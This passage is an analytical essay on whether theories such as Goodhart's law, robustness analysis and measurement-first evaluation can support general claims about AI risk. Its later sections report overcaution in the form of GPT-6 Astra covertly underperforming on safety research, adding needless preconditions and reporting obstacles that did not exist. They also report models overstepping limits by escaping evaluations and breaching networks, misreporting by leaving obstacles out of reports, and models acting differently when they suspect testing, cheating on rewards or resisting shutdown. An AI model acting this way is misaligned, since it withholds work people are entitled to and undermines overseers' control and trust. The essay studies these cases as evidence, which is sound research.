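When the error has a thicker tail than the true goal, the candidates with the very highest scores have enormous errors and are about average on the true goal. Strict selection then loses everything that mild selection gained, but it does no worse than picking at random. Unlimited harm requires errors that are most extreme where the goal is worst, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed such a case to show that it is possible. Goodhart's law is therefore an if-then claim about errors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly concludes that stronger optimisation of a proxy does not always reduce performance on the target.

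A high correlation between measure and goal offers little protection when the tail is thick. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. They also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it shows, using a measure that underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure's correlation with the user's true satisfaction was 0.8, but the version with the best measured score had a true score of only 986, while the best available was 56,539.

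### The extinction-level version

Some arguments about AI rely on claims far stronger than if-then claims. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) define "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a model must contain for anyone to learn from it whether the usual argument for the hypothesis works.

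That argument is roughly as follows. People will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as happiness are hard to define in physical terms. An agent with an imperfect goal has reason to take apart the surroundings that humans need to live and use them as resources. If it is powerful enough, it will get around any restriction that people place on it.

If somebody argues that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon cannot test the argument, however exact the rest of it is. Kovarik and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the extinction argument and arrive at five conditions:

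1. The modeller must have tried to represent the real situation with reasonable accuracy. Chess is a fine model of the game that people play for fun and a poor one of a medieval war.
2. The things that humans care about cannot be basic elements of the model. If the agent has one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm", the difficulty of specifying values has disappeared.
3. The agent must be able to change or dismantle almost anything.
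4. Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
5. At least one way round restrictions must exist. The agent might work through others who respond flexibly, copy itself, tamper with restrictions that are part of its environment, or exploit something its designers did not know about.

A theorist can analyse a model rigorously if they can find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. People have managed this for simple decision problems and for some variants of poker. Each of the five conditions makes this harder. A model without "happiness" as a basic variable has to contain the details that make a person happy. If the agent can take anything apart, the theorist cannot treat a building or a computer as one fixed object. If other people respond flexibly, the calculation becomes a game against opponents who are very hard to model. The real world meets all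 five conditions, and nobody can compute optimal strategies for it. Kovarik and colleagues describe a series of artificial environments that each lack one of the conditions, and even those are too complicated to solve.

*Extinction Risks from AI* concludes that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it exists. It also gives two reasons to be less pessimistic. The hypothesis concerns arbitrarily powerful optimisation, which may never exist, and researchers may be able to split the question into parts that simpler models can handle.

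Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a theorem that shows what a solvable model leaves out. In their model, a designer has preferences over outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment perfectly maximises a proxy for them. For the result to be safe, the proxy must carry at least *D*/*p* bits of information about the designer's preferences. Here *p* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. *D* grows with the gap between the performance the designer requires and what the agent would achieve with a meaningless goal. Roughly, the designer must identify very many acceptable outcomes, because most will turn out to be unattainable.

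The size of this requirement depends on *D* and *p*. In the simplest version of the model, suppose that one outcome in a thousand is acceptable, *p* is one in a million, and the designer wants an acceptable result half the time. *D* is then about 4 bits, and the theorem requires at least 4 million bits, about as much as a novel in plain text. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure for a coding agent to be millions or billions of terabytes, but nobody has measured *D* or *p*.

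The theorem also assumes that learning the designer's opinion of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the proof to outcomes that fall into known groups, with independent preferences between groups. They assume, rather than derive, that an agent with a meaningless goal would do terrible damage in the settings they have in mind. They also prove that if developers limit how hard the agent optimises, even a proxy with little information can improve on having no AI at all. Yet they state in their abstract that the results apply to any objective that the AI industry now produces, an empirical claim that the proof cannot establish.

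### What *Take Goodhart Seriously* proves

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from ordinary facts about machine learning that developers must limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Some steps in the argument are much better supported than others.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A trained model does not exactly satisfy its training objective in the real world | Close to certain, since data, model size and computing power are finite |
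| The objective does not fully capture what developers want | Argued from the difficulty of writing preferences down |
| Optimising an imperfect measure very hard can do harm | Proved for particular probability distributions |
| For general-purpose AI, this harm is what to expect | Assumed, as a "plausible default" |
| Nobody can locate the turning point in advance | Argued: people cannot study the error without an exact statement of the goal |
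| Strongly optimised agents will resist control | Assumed from instrumental convergence, with some experiments cited as early signs |

The first claim is true but doesn't specify how large the shortfall is. Maier and colleagues divide the shortfall into errors from a limited model, limited data and imperfect optimisation. They treat each error as zero or more, but the optimisation error can be negative because stopping training early sometimes improves performance on new data. The total is still almost never zero.

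Their case depends most on the assumption that harm is the default. Maier and colleagues defend it by noting that the error can grow along many dimensions that the training objective leaves unconstrained. But many dimensions do not by themselves produce a thick tail. If the errors are independent and none dominates, the central limit theorem suggests that their sum will look roughly normal, and for normal errors El-Mhamdi and Hoang found only a very weak effect. Errors that reinforce one another, as in the recommendation example, could produce a thick tail. The assumption therefore depends on which kind of error general-purpose systems have, which is an empirical question.

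### How broad is the condition?

Critics of the if-then view reply that every claim is conditional, so the important question is how many real cases meet the condition. Water boils at 100 °C only at a certain pressure, for example, but cookbooks can reasonably leave that out. A review of Rodrik's book published by the Independent Institute defends economists in this way. According to the reviewer, economists who say that minimum wages reduce employment have judged that the relevant labour markets are very competitive, rather than confused a model with reality. The reviewer thinks that extra caveats would mislead the public.

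The critics are right that being conditional is not a defect, and the theorem about world models is valuable because its condition is broad enough to cover many competent agents. But a derivation cannot establish how widely its condition holds in the world. The economists made a factual judgement, and the results of Azar and colleagues count against it for at least a third of the markets they studied. Perhaps no system will ever meet the condition "any goal pursued to the extreme".

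The range of systems a result applies to also changes. Rodrik quotes John Maynard Keynes's remark that the material economists study is not homogeneous through time, and AI systems change much faster than economies. A result whose condition fails for every current system may apply to most systems in a few years, so it is worth keeping and checking again.

### Who owes the evidence?

An economist can run Rodrik's checks by counting the employers in a town, but nobody can inspect an AI system that does not exist yet, and the most worrying claims are about such systems. Kovarik and colleagues add that people should not test the extinction hypothesis by experiment unless they are already confident that it is false. Even indirect evidence typically requires building more powerful AI. Someone who insists on checking the condition first may therefore be asking for evidence that nobody can safely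 collect. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should stop well short of the turning point, because loss of control would be irreversible and nobody knows where that point is. Anyone who doubts the claim would then have to show that its condition fails.

This is persuasive as advice about decisions. People insure houses that will probably never burn down. An effective precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of disaster exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the disaster's cost, and that ratio can be tiny. But the probability that justifies a precaution may be far too low to justify a default claim. A 2% chance that future systems will meet the condition could be reason enough to limit training, but it wouldn't justify telling people that most such systems will escape control.

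The 2% also needs support. If deriving a catastrophe from a framework were enough to shift the burden of proof, two frameworks could justify opposite precautions. Limits on AI also reduce what a system can achieve for people, as Marklund and colleagues stress. People who warn of a catastrophe should therefore give some reason to think that a particular kind of system could meet the condition, such as a training process that would produce it or a weaker system that already meets part of it. After that, the developer who wants to continue is usually best placed to supply the missing evidence, much of which is safe to collect. For example, Biyani and colleagues used shutdown tests to examine how current models treat one restriction, without having to build a dangerous system.

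## The view that several frameworks must agree

Rodrik's checks work only where somebody can find out which assumptions hold, and population biologists in the 1960s usually couldn't. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins estimated that a faithful model of interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would take a lifetime each. Every usable model was therefore partly false, and it was hard to tell whether a result came from the model's biology or its simplifications. Levins, who wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", proposed studying the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to similar results, the result probably doesn't depend on any particular simplification.

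People who hold this view distrust a general claim about AI systems that rests on one framework, and trust it more when optimisation theory, economics and evolutionary theory all lead to it. Philosophers call this method robustness analysis.

### A result that survives changes of model

If a farmer sprays a field with a poison that kills both an insect pest and the predators that eat it, the pest may become more common. This is the Volterra principle, named after the mathematician Vito Volterra. The philosopher Michael Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, starts from the simplest model of it, where *V* is the number of prey and *P* the number of predators:

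d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*

Here *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* is the death rate of the predators, *a* measures how well predators catch prey, and *b* measures how many new predators result from each catch. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the average populations, which are *m*/(*ab*) prey and *r*/*a* predators. The average number of prey depends on how fast the predators die, not on how fast the prey breed. The poison lowers *r* and raises *m*, so predators become rarer and prey more common.

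This might be an artefact of the simple equations, which let the prey multiply without limit when there are no predators. A second model slows the prey's growth as they approach the largest number the field can support. Suppose *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2, and the poison lowers *r* from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises *m* from 0.3 to 0.4.

| Model | Prey without poison | Prey with poison | Predators without poison | Predators with poison |
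|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey can multiply without limit | 150 | 200 | 60 | 50 |
| The field supports at most 1,000 prey | 150 | 200 | 51 | 40 |

The limit changes much else about the model. In the simple version, the two populations rise and fall in regular cycles forever, but even a slight limit on the prey ends these cycles. The Volterra principle still holds, and Weisberg finds that it also holds when each predator can eat only so much. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, also obtained it from simulations that track individual animals instead of population totals.

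Other results fail the test. In the standard equation for a population with limited resources, a population that can grow faster may be smaller on average, because it also shrinks faster when it exceeds *K*, the number the environment can support. But if extra predators remove a fixed fraction *p* of the population, it settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which rises with the growth rate *r*. Levins therefore refused to treat the original result as a biological fact.

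Weisberg states the surviving result as a conditional claim. If prey growth mostly controls the number of predators, and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey, then, other things being equal, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators. Robustness analysis thus produces the same kind of claim that Rodrik recommends, and adds evidence that the result doesn't also depend on the modeller's simplifications.

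### Can false models be evidence for anything?

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993) that comparing models tells us nothing about the world unless we know that at least one of them is true. If we do know that, anything that follows from all of them is true. We can't draw that conclusion if we know that they are all false or don't know whether any is true, and biologists are nearly always in one of those two situations, which is why they wanted to compare models. The models may agree only because they share a false assumption.

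Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that models are not simply true or false. Each combines a common core, which the biologist believes or wants to test, with a variable part added for convenience. If the core implies the result when combined with each variable part, and the variable parts cover every admissible alternative, then the core alone implies it. If the variable parts cover only some of the alternatives, our confidence should depend on how wide a range they span. Observation is still needed to choose the core and to test what follows from it.

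Weisberg's reply is similar. Robustness analysis identifies a conditional claim, and our confidence that it applies to real animals comes from earlier successes in describing populations with equations of this kind. Anyone predicting the effect of a pesticide on a particular field must also show that the common structure is present there and that no other cause overrides it.

These are good replies, but they concede most of the point, because agreement among models can show that a result follows from the core, and the core needs its own support. In *Robustness analysis*, a review of the debate, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) find a general consensus that robustness alone is not evidence that a result is true of the world. In *Going Outside the Model*, Bycroft (2010) argues that both replies also miss Orzack and Sober's main criticism, which concerned whether the models are independent.

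### Are the lies independent?

The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, compared the use of several methods to triangulation. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach explains Wimsatt's calculation in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*. If three methods are each wrong 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three will be wrong together only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Wimsatt also warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people assume on weak evidence that their methods are independent.

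Schupbach shows that the predator–prey models don't fit the calculation. A model in which predators never get full may share nearly all its other simplifications with one in which they do, so someone who learns that the first is unreliable should also doubt the second.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, defend a more modest kind of independence. Two simplifications are independent if nobody has a prior reason to think they distort the result in the same way. For example, economists who study why firms cluster in cities get the same result whether they assume transport costs rise in proportion to distance or a fraction of the goods is lost on the way. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that robustness analysis fails if a whole field never questions its core assumptions.

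Margherita Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that even this defence goes too far, because it treats the models' results as statistically independent once we know the truth. That is reasonable for bathroom scales. If scales from several manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that you weigh 300 pounds, because your weight causes each reading. Once you know your weight, learning what one working scale shows doesn't help you predict what another will show. Models are different because the insects in the field don't cause the models' results. If you already know that pesticides increase pests, learning that one model implies this should make you more confident that a second model with the same core implies it too, so the two results are not independent.

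Harris then considers a better version of the argument, in which we take the causal link between core and result as known and ask whether the models' results are independent given that link. This version also fails in most cases, because models usually share simplifications as well as a core. A later reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts that the models violate the independence condition and that their agreement doesn't by itself establish a result, but argues that showing robustness still has benefits.

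Schupbach himself proposes that a new result can help by ruling out an explanation that earlier results left open. In the nineteenth century, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and suspected that something about those particular grains was the cause. He tried other pollens, then other organic matter, then inorganic particles, and they all jiggled. The experiments were not independent, since each was almost identical to the one before, but each ruled out another explanation. Similarly, a model with predators that get full rules out the possibility that the Volterra principle depends on predators never getting full. However, adding more such models cannot rule out a mistake that they all share.

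### What the AI arguments share

Optimisation theory, economics and evolutionary theory all seem to predict AI systems that pursue goals and gather resources. Houkes and colleagues note that the case for independence is strongest when a result survives a change of the whole mathematical framework, and that such results are hard to find. The agreement about AI would be an impressive example if it were genuine. However, Levins specified the shared core of his models in advance, whereas nobody designed these three arguments as variations on one model, so we have to work out what they share.

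The most important candidate is the assumption that an AI system is a unified agent, with one set of aims that persists over time and governs everything it does. Optimisation theory makes this assumption because a reward function belongs to a single agent that maximises it. The principal-agent model in economics makes it too, since Su's assistant solves an optimisation problem when it adds up its future payoffs and chooses the larger sum. If real systems are not unified agents, both arguments fail, so their agreement adds very little support.

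Evolutionary theory is a better check. It doesn't assume that systems want anything, so it shows that the prediction of long-lived AI systems doesn't depend on systems that plan. But concluding that the systems that spread will gather resources in pursuit of goals requires a further assumption, either that these are the systems people copy or that the systems arrange their own copying. The second assumption usually reintroduces a unified agent.

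The evolutionary argument also overlaps with the economic argument that companies will build goal-directed systems because customers pay for them. Companies decide which systems get computing power and use, and they base this largely on what sells, so sales largely determine which systems are fittest. Saying that the market rewards goal-directed systems can therefore be the same claim as saying that selection favours them. If customers turned out to prefer narrow, obedient tools, both arguments would lose their force.

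Researchers can also produce agreement by choosing which models to keep. Houkes and colleagues mention an argument that Weisberg and Reisman set aside one simulation of individual animals, which didn't show the Volterra principle, in favour of a more sophisticated one that did. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that a scientific community corrects for this, because rivals have an incentive to show that each other's results are fragile. The study of AI has some rivalry of this kind. Lo and Zhao disagree with Hendrycks about which systems selection favours, and their disagreement shows that the answer depends on an assumption about who decides which systems come back after a failure.

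### What three arguments are worth

How much several arguments should together raise your confidence in a claim depends heavily on whether they are independent. Suppose you think a claim about AI is 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. Under Bayes' rule, an argument should triple your odds if you would be three times as likely to find such a convincing argument when the claim is true as when it is false. Three independent arguments of that strength multiply the odds by 27, raising them to 6.75 to 1, a probability of about 87%.

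Now suppose that all three arguments rest on one shared step, which is the only part open to doubt. Anyone who accepts this step in the first argument should expect the second and third to succeed too, whether or not the claim is true. Only the first argument adds evidence, so the odds become 0.75 to 1, a probability of about 43%. The same three arguments can make the claim very likely or somewhat less likely than not, depending on whether they share a doubtful step.

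Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that future AI systems will be unified agents, and the arguments provide no evidence about whether they will be. If they are, the arguments are independent; if they aren't, the arguments are worthless. The probability of the claim is then the average of 87% and 20%, or about 54%. A hundred more arguments of the same kind could never raise it above 60%, because it would remain 20% if future systems weren't unified agents. Evidence about the shared assumption would be far more useful. If it raised your confidence in unified agents from 50% to 90%, the original three arguments would make the claim about 80% likely.

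The factor of 3 is only an illustration, and nobody knows what factor the real arguments deserve.

### One word for several properties

Multiplying the odds also makes sense only if every argument supports the same claim. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that the arguments about "goal-directedness" do. The case she examines gives three reasons to expect goal-directed AI: such systems are economically valuable, training may produce them by accident, and coherence arguments suggest that partly goal-directed systems will become more so. But to argue that goal-directed systems would be dangerous, the case relies on a demanding version of the idea, full utility maximisation.

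Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a system that pushes towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. A thermostat is a very weak one. A household robot could tidy rooms reliably by following an enormous list of if-then rules, but nothing in those rules would lead it to find new ways to tidy or to make itself more consistent. A system at the other end of the range keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

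The three reasons don't clearly favour the same part of this range. Buyers want a system that can take an objective and work out the steps, but if maximisers are hard to direct safely, buyers have a reason to stop well short of them. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Coherence arguments favour maximisation, but they show only that an inconsistent system has some reason to change, and its changes may not remove the inconsistency. A system that prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples could notice a problem with oranges, revalue them, and still have circular preferences about the other fruit. Grace didn't know what training naturally produces, but guessed that the systems of 2022 were closer to the rule-following robot.

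Companies now run AI agents in large numbers, so there is clearly demand for systems that carry out objectives, but this doesn't show how close those systems are to being maximisers. Grace adds that each of these pressures has a finite strength, and that nobody has measured the pressures or the degree of goal-directedness that would lead to disaster.

If the three arguments support three different properties, their effects on the odds don't combine. Starting from 20% for each property, we get three claims at 43% each instead of one at 87%, and the argument for catastrophe needs the most demanding of the three. Defenders can reasonably reply that the properties differ in degree, so evidence for a weaker kind of goal-directedness is some evidence for a stronger kind. Each further argument would then multiply the odds by something between 1 and 3.

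### Four disciplines and one sweeping conclusion

Using many frameworks doesn't prevent overreach. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) studies general intelligence through the "lenses" of AI research, anthropology, law and economics. It lists 23 properties that any general intelligence supposedly needs, including causal reasoning, a body, and the ability to take part in institutions. Bakshi keeps a property only if at least two independent traditions support it. He concludes that no single architectural advance can produce AGI, and neither can continued scaling alone (training larger models with more data and computing power).

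The traditions are less independent than they look, since anthropology, law and economics all study human beings. Bakshi acknowledges that humans are the only available example of general intelligence, and tries to separate the properties any intelligence needs from those humans happen to have by asking whether a system without a given property would fail across some substantial range of tasks. But Bakshi admits that the evidence doesn't settle this for several properties, including social intelligence and having a body, and gives the full analysis for only six of the 23 properties.

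The main inference is also weak. Bakshi argues that the properties belong to different levels of description, so nobody can define one in terms of another, and infers that progress on one won't carry over to the rest. Nobody can define muscle strength in terms of bone density either, but lifting weights increases both. Whether scaling likewise improves several properties at once is an empirical question.

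Bakshi's main example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests meant to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 87.5% on the first version in December 2024, but similar models scored from single digits to roughly 20% on the harder second version, released in March 2025. Bakshi presents this drop as capturing the whole argument. However, leading systems had scored in single digits on the first version for five years before o3's jump, so low scores soon after a test's release are poor evidence about what later models will do. Models have since largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025.

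Bakshi proposes five tests that could refute the theory. One would compare scores for causal reasoning with scores for connecting words to what they refer to, across at least ten model families. A correlation above 0.7 would count against the theory. Running such a test would be more useful than adding a fifth discipline. Bakshi calls the list provisional and does not claim that AGI is impossible, but a provisional list cannot support a conclusion about everything that scaling could achieve.

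## The view that measurement should come before theory

Many people who build and evaluate AI systems would measure first and theorise afterwards, whereas Bakshi worked out a theory of general intelligence and then proposed tests of it. AI systems are in some ways easier to study than animals or economies, because researchers can copy a model exactly, give every copy the same task, change one sentence in the instructions and count what happens. Levins had no practical way to collect the data he needed, but Biyani and colleagues ran thousands of shutdown tests. On the measurement-first view, general claims about AI should be built up from such observations, and frameworks are useful mainly for suggesting what to test.

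### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they doubt that this will lead to a loss of human control, partly because of the kind of evidence offered for that conclusion.

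Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes a disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They use the word for risks whose uncertainty more evidence could resolve. In early 2025, astronomers estimated that the asteroid YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either 0% or 100%, and further measurements resolved the question. By contrast, more observation now would do little to settle a 10% forecast of nuclear war in the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor put misalignment in the same category as the asteroid because the argument for it rests on assumptions, and research can test whether those hold for the systems people build. A speculative risk could turn out to be large or zero, which is a reason to measure it soon. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a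 major goal.

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI that takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this scenario by arguing that organisations don't give important decisions to untested systems. A robot that shoplifted when told to fetch paperclips quickly would be withdrawn for repair long before anyone let it run a factory. This is a fair description of how careful organisations adopt technology, but their argument holds only if a system that behaves well with small responsibilities also behaves well with large ones. They recognise one exception, a system that behaves well only until it has enough power. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can tackle with tests and by examining a model's internal workings.

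They also rely on a framework of their own. Their prediction that AI will transform the economy slowly comes largely from the history of general-purpose technologies. For example, factories needed nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around production lines. Applying that history to AI also requires the bridging assumption that AI spreads through an economy roughly as electric motors did.

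### What a test measures

Measuring first still requires checking whether a test measures what people take it to measure, a property called construct validity. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows very little about whether it could practise law, because the exam tests recall of legal knowledge and largely leaves out the skills that are hard to grade. Poor construct validity can be a serious problem even when the numbers look good. The health software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that appeared accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting the doctors' own diagnoses.

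Since 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor have concentrated on better measurement. *Towards a science of AI agent reliability* (2026), which they wrote with Rabanser, points out that the AI industry has no good tools for measuring how reliable an agent is, or even a good definition of reliability. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to evaluate the safety of advanced AI.

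Narayanan and Kapoor also promote "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give agents one long, realistic task and report in detail what happens. Benchmarks can't easily cover such tasks, partly because of the cost. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In their newsletter, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues objected that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Google also didn't report checking whether the agents had copied existing code, although students often write simple operating systems and many are public. Kapoor and his colleagues still counted the experiment as more evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. This claim is much narrower than Google's. It is a good example of building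 a general claim from observation because it also draws on similar experiments.

### The engineer and the philosopher in 2022

People were already arguing about how well current AI systems predict later ones before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. That January, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt contrasted two ways of thinking about AI risk in *More Is Different for AI*. In the engineering approach, you start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to grow. In the philosophy approach, you ask what extremely advanced systems would be like and take thought experiments such as the paperclip maximiser seriously. Steinhardt thought people in machine learning typically relied on about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy when making predictions, and he recommended something closer to half and half.

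Steinhardt's reason came from the history of engineering. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he used "emergence" to mean qualitative changes caused by increases in scale. For instance, researchers had discussed machine learning since the 1950s, but it became the dominant approach to AI only in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers could store enough data. If scaling up keeps producing new kinds of behaviour, measurements of today's systems are a poor guide to tomorrow's. One reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence came from engineering and that he had given no case in which philosophers made better forecasts. Steinhardt answered that the engineering and philosophical approaches had contrasting strengths and limitations. The objection was a good one, because emergence is a reason to distrust extrapolation but doesn't make thought experiments more accurate.

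### Findings that did not carry over

The models of 2025 and 2026 provide a better test of extrapolation than Steinhardt had. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 model scored 74.2% using tools. A general claim that AI systems can't answer such questions would have been well supported when the test came out and false within two years.

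Extending the trend instead of the latest score gives an impossible result if the trend is a straight line. The two scores are 22 months apart, and a line through them rises about 3 percentage points a month and passes 100% in the summer of 2027. Choosing a more sensible curve requires some idea of why scores rise and what will slow them down.

The direction of change is easy to guess for capabilities but much harder to guess for behaviour. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorisation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Anyone who had concluded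 from Sol that capable agents tend to overstep their limits would have been wrong about Astra, at least on this test.

Astra had a problem that Sol had not shown. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that on safety projects Astra added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI published its investigation in November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the experiment in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026). OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks with identical technical content and changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety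 version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Sol showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI then removed some of the runs, based on the reasoning the model writes out as it works, to see what the gap depended on.

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Leaving out explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also leaving out runs where the reasoning showed a decision to withhold help covertly | 4.7 |
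| Also leaving out runs where the reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Ethical doubt therefore seems connected with the lost work. But the last step may also have removed the tasks on which the two framings differed most, so the pattern doesn't prove that doubt caused the gap. OpenAI also found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, from close to zero early on to 6 points, but it could not identify the exact cause.

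This case counts against generalising from tests of one model, because every measurement of Sol would have supported the claim that OpenAI's models work equally hard on safety research. It counts less against the measurement-first view as a whole, because people found the problem by using the affected model, and a simple experiment then showed how large it was.

Theory did help researchers decide what to look for. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), points out that the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Redwood Research had already been looking for signs that AI systems might sabotage safety research. People worried most that a misaligned system would do this to make its successors misaligned too. OpenAI found no evidence of such a strategy in Astra and thinks the simplest explanation is excessive caution. Telling the model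 to be careful made the performance gap 50% larger. Theorists had therefore identified the right behaviour but probably expected it for the wrong reason, although OpenAI can't rule out motives that never appeared in the model's written reasoning.

Findings sometimes carry over from one model to another. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. But Digital Trends reports in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra, the model in between, was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set, and that OpenAI cancelled its release.

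The cancellation is good evidence for testing every new model, since nobody had to predict the problem to catch it. However, a model can do damage before its release. Digital Trends also describes an agent that got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, after which the company stopped the affected training run and paused similar work. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that models often suspect they are being tested. Anthropic has found that in some scenarios they then change their behaviour, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026).

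### Which findings extend to future systems?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. In every training level, an agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs right behave the same way. Testing on another thousand such levels would make people more confident without showing them which agent they had. To think of moving the coin, they need a hypothesis about what the agent might have learned.

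Researchers therefore need some theory to predict which measured results will extend to new situations and new models. They need measurement just as much, because they can't work out from the mathematics of reward which of the two agents a training run has produced. Researchers who study whether models have coherent preferences or pursue instrumental goals during training are trying to supply this kind of evidence.

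People who put measurement first can answer that they don't need to extrapolate far, because they can test each new model, give it more responsibility gradually and keep watching it after release. For problems the tests miss, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, which means strengthening defences throughout society to limit the damage. Well-protected computers make a hospital safer whichever model misbehaves, so the protection doesn't depend on a theory of which one will. The answer is strong for failures that people can recover from, but tests of current models can't establish that people will be able to recover from the failures of future ones.

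Another answer is to look for regularities in how developers train models. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes this approach in his 2026 Hinton Lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, the finding should extend to any future model trained the same way. Developers know whether a model meets that condition because they choose the training methods.

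Christiano's explanation could still be correct, although Astra looks like a counterexample because it lost marks by doing less work. OpenAI found that one automated grader in its training process sometimes scored covert withholding above either an open refusal or a complete answer, but couldn't show that this grader was responsible. Training a similar model without the grader would be one way to find out.

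Defenders of theory answer that the most important measurements may come too late. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that people shouldn't give some risks low priority by labeling them "speculative", and that they should prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. A theorist can agree that every assumption needs checking and still work out its consequences before anyone can check it.

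Testers can apply the world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues to new agents because they can check its condition on each one. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem about what a capable system will try to do. Researchers who extend a finding about shutdown or the pursuit of power to future models still have to guess which features of today's training produced the behaviour and which will last.

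## Whether results about optimal policies apply to trained systems

Results about optimal policies are the nearest thing to a theorem about what capable systems will try to do. Turner and colleagues have proved that, in many simplified worlds, most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Few people dispute the proofs, but researchers disagree about what they imply for trained systems, since developers don't choose goals at random.

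### From a thesis to a theorem

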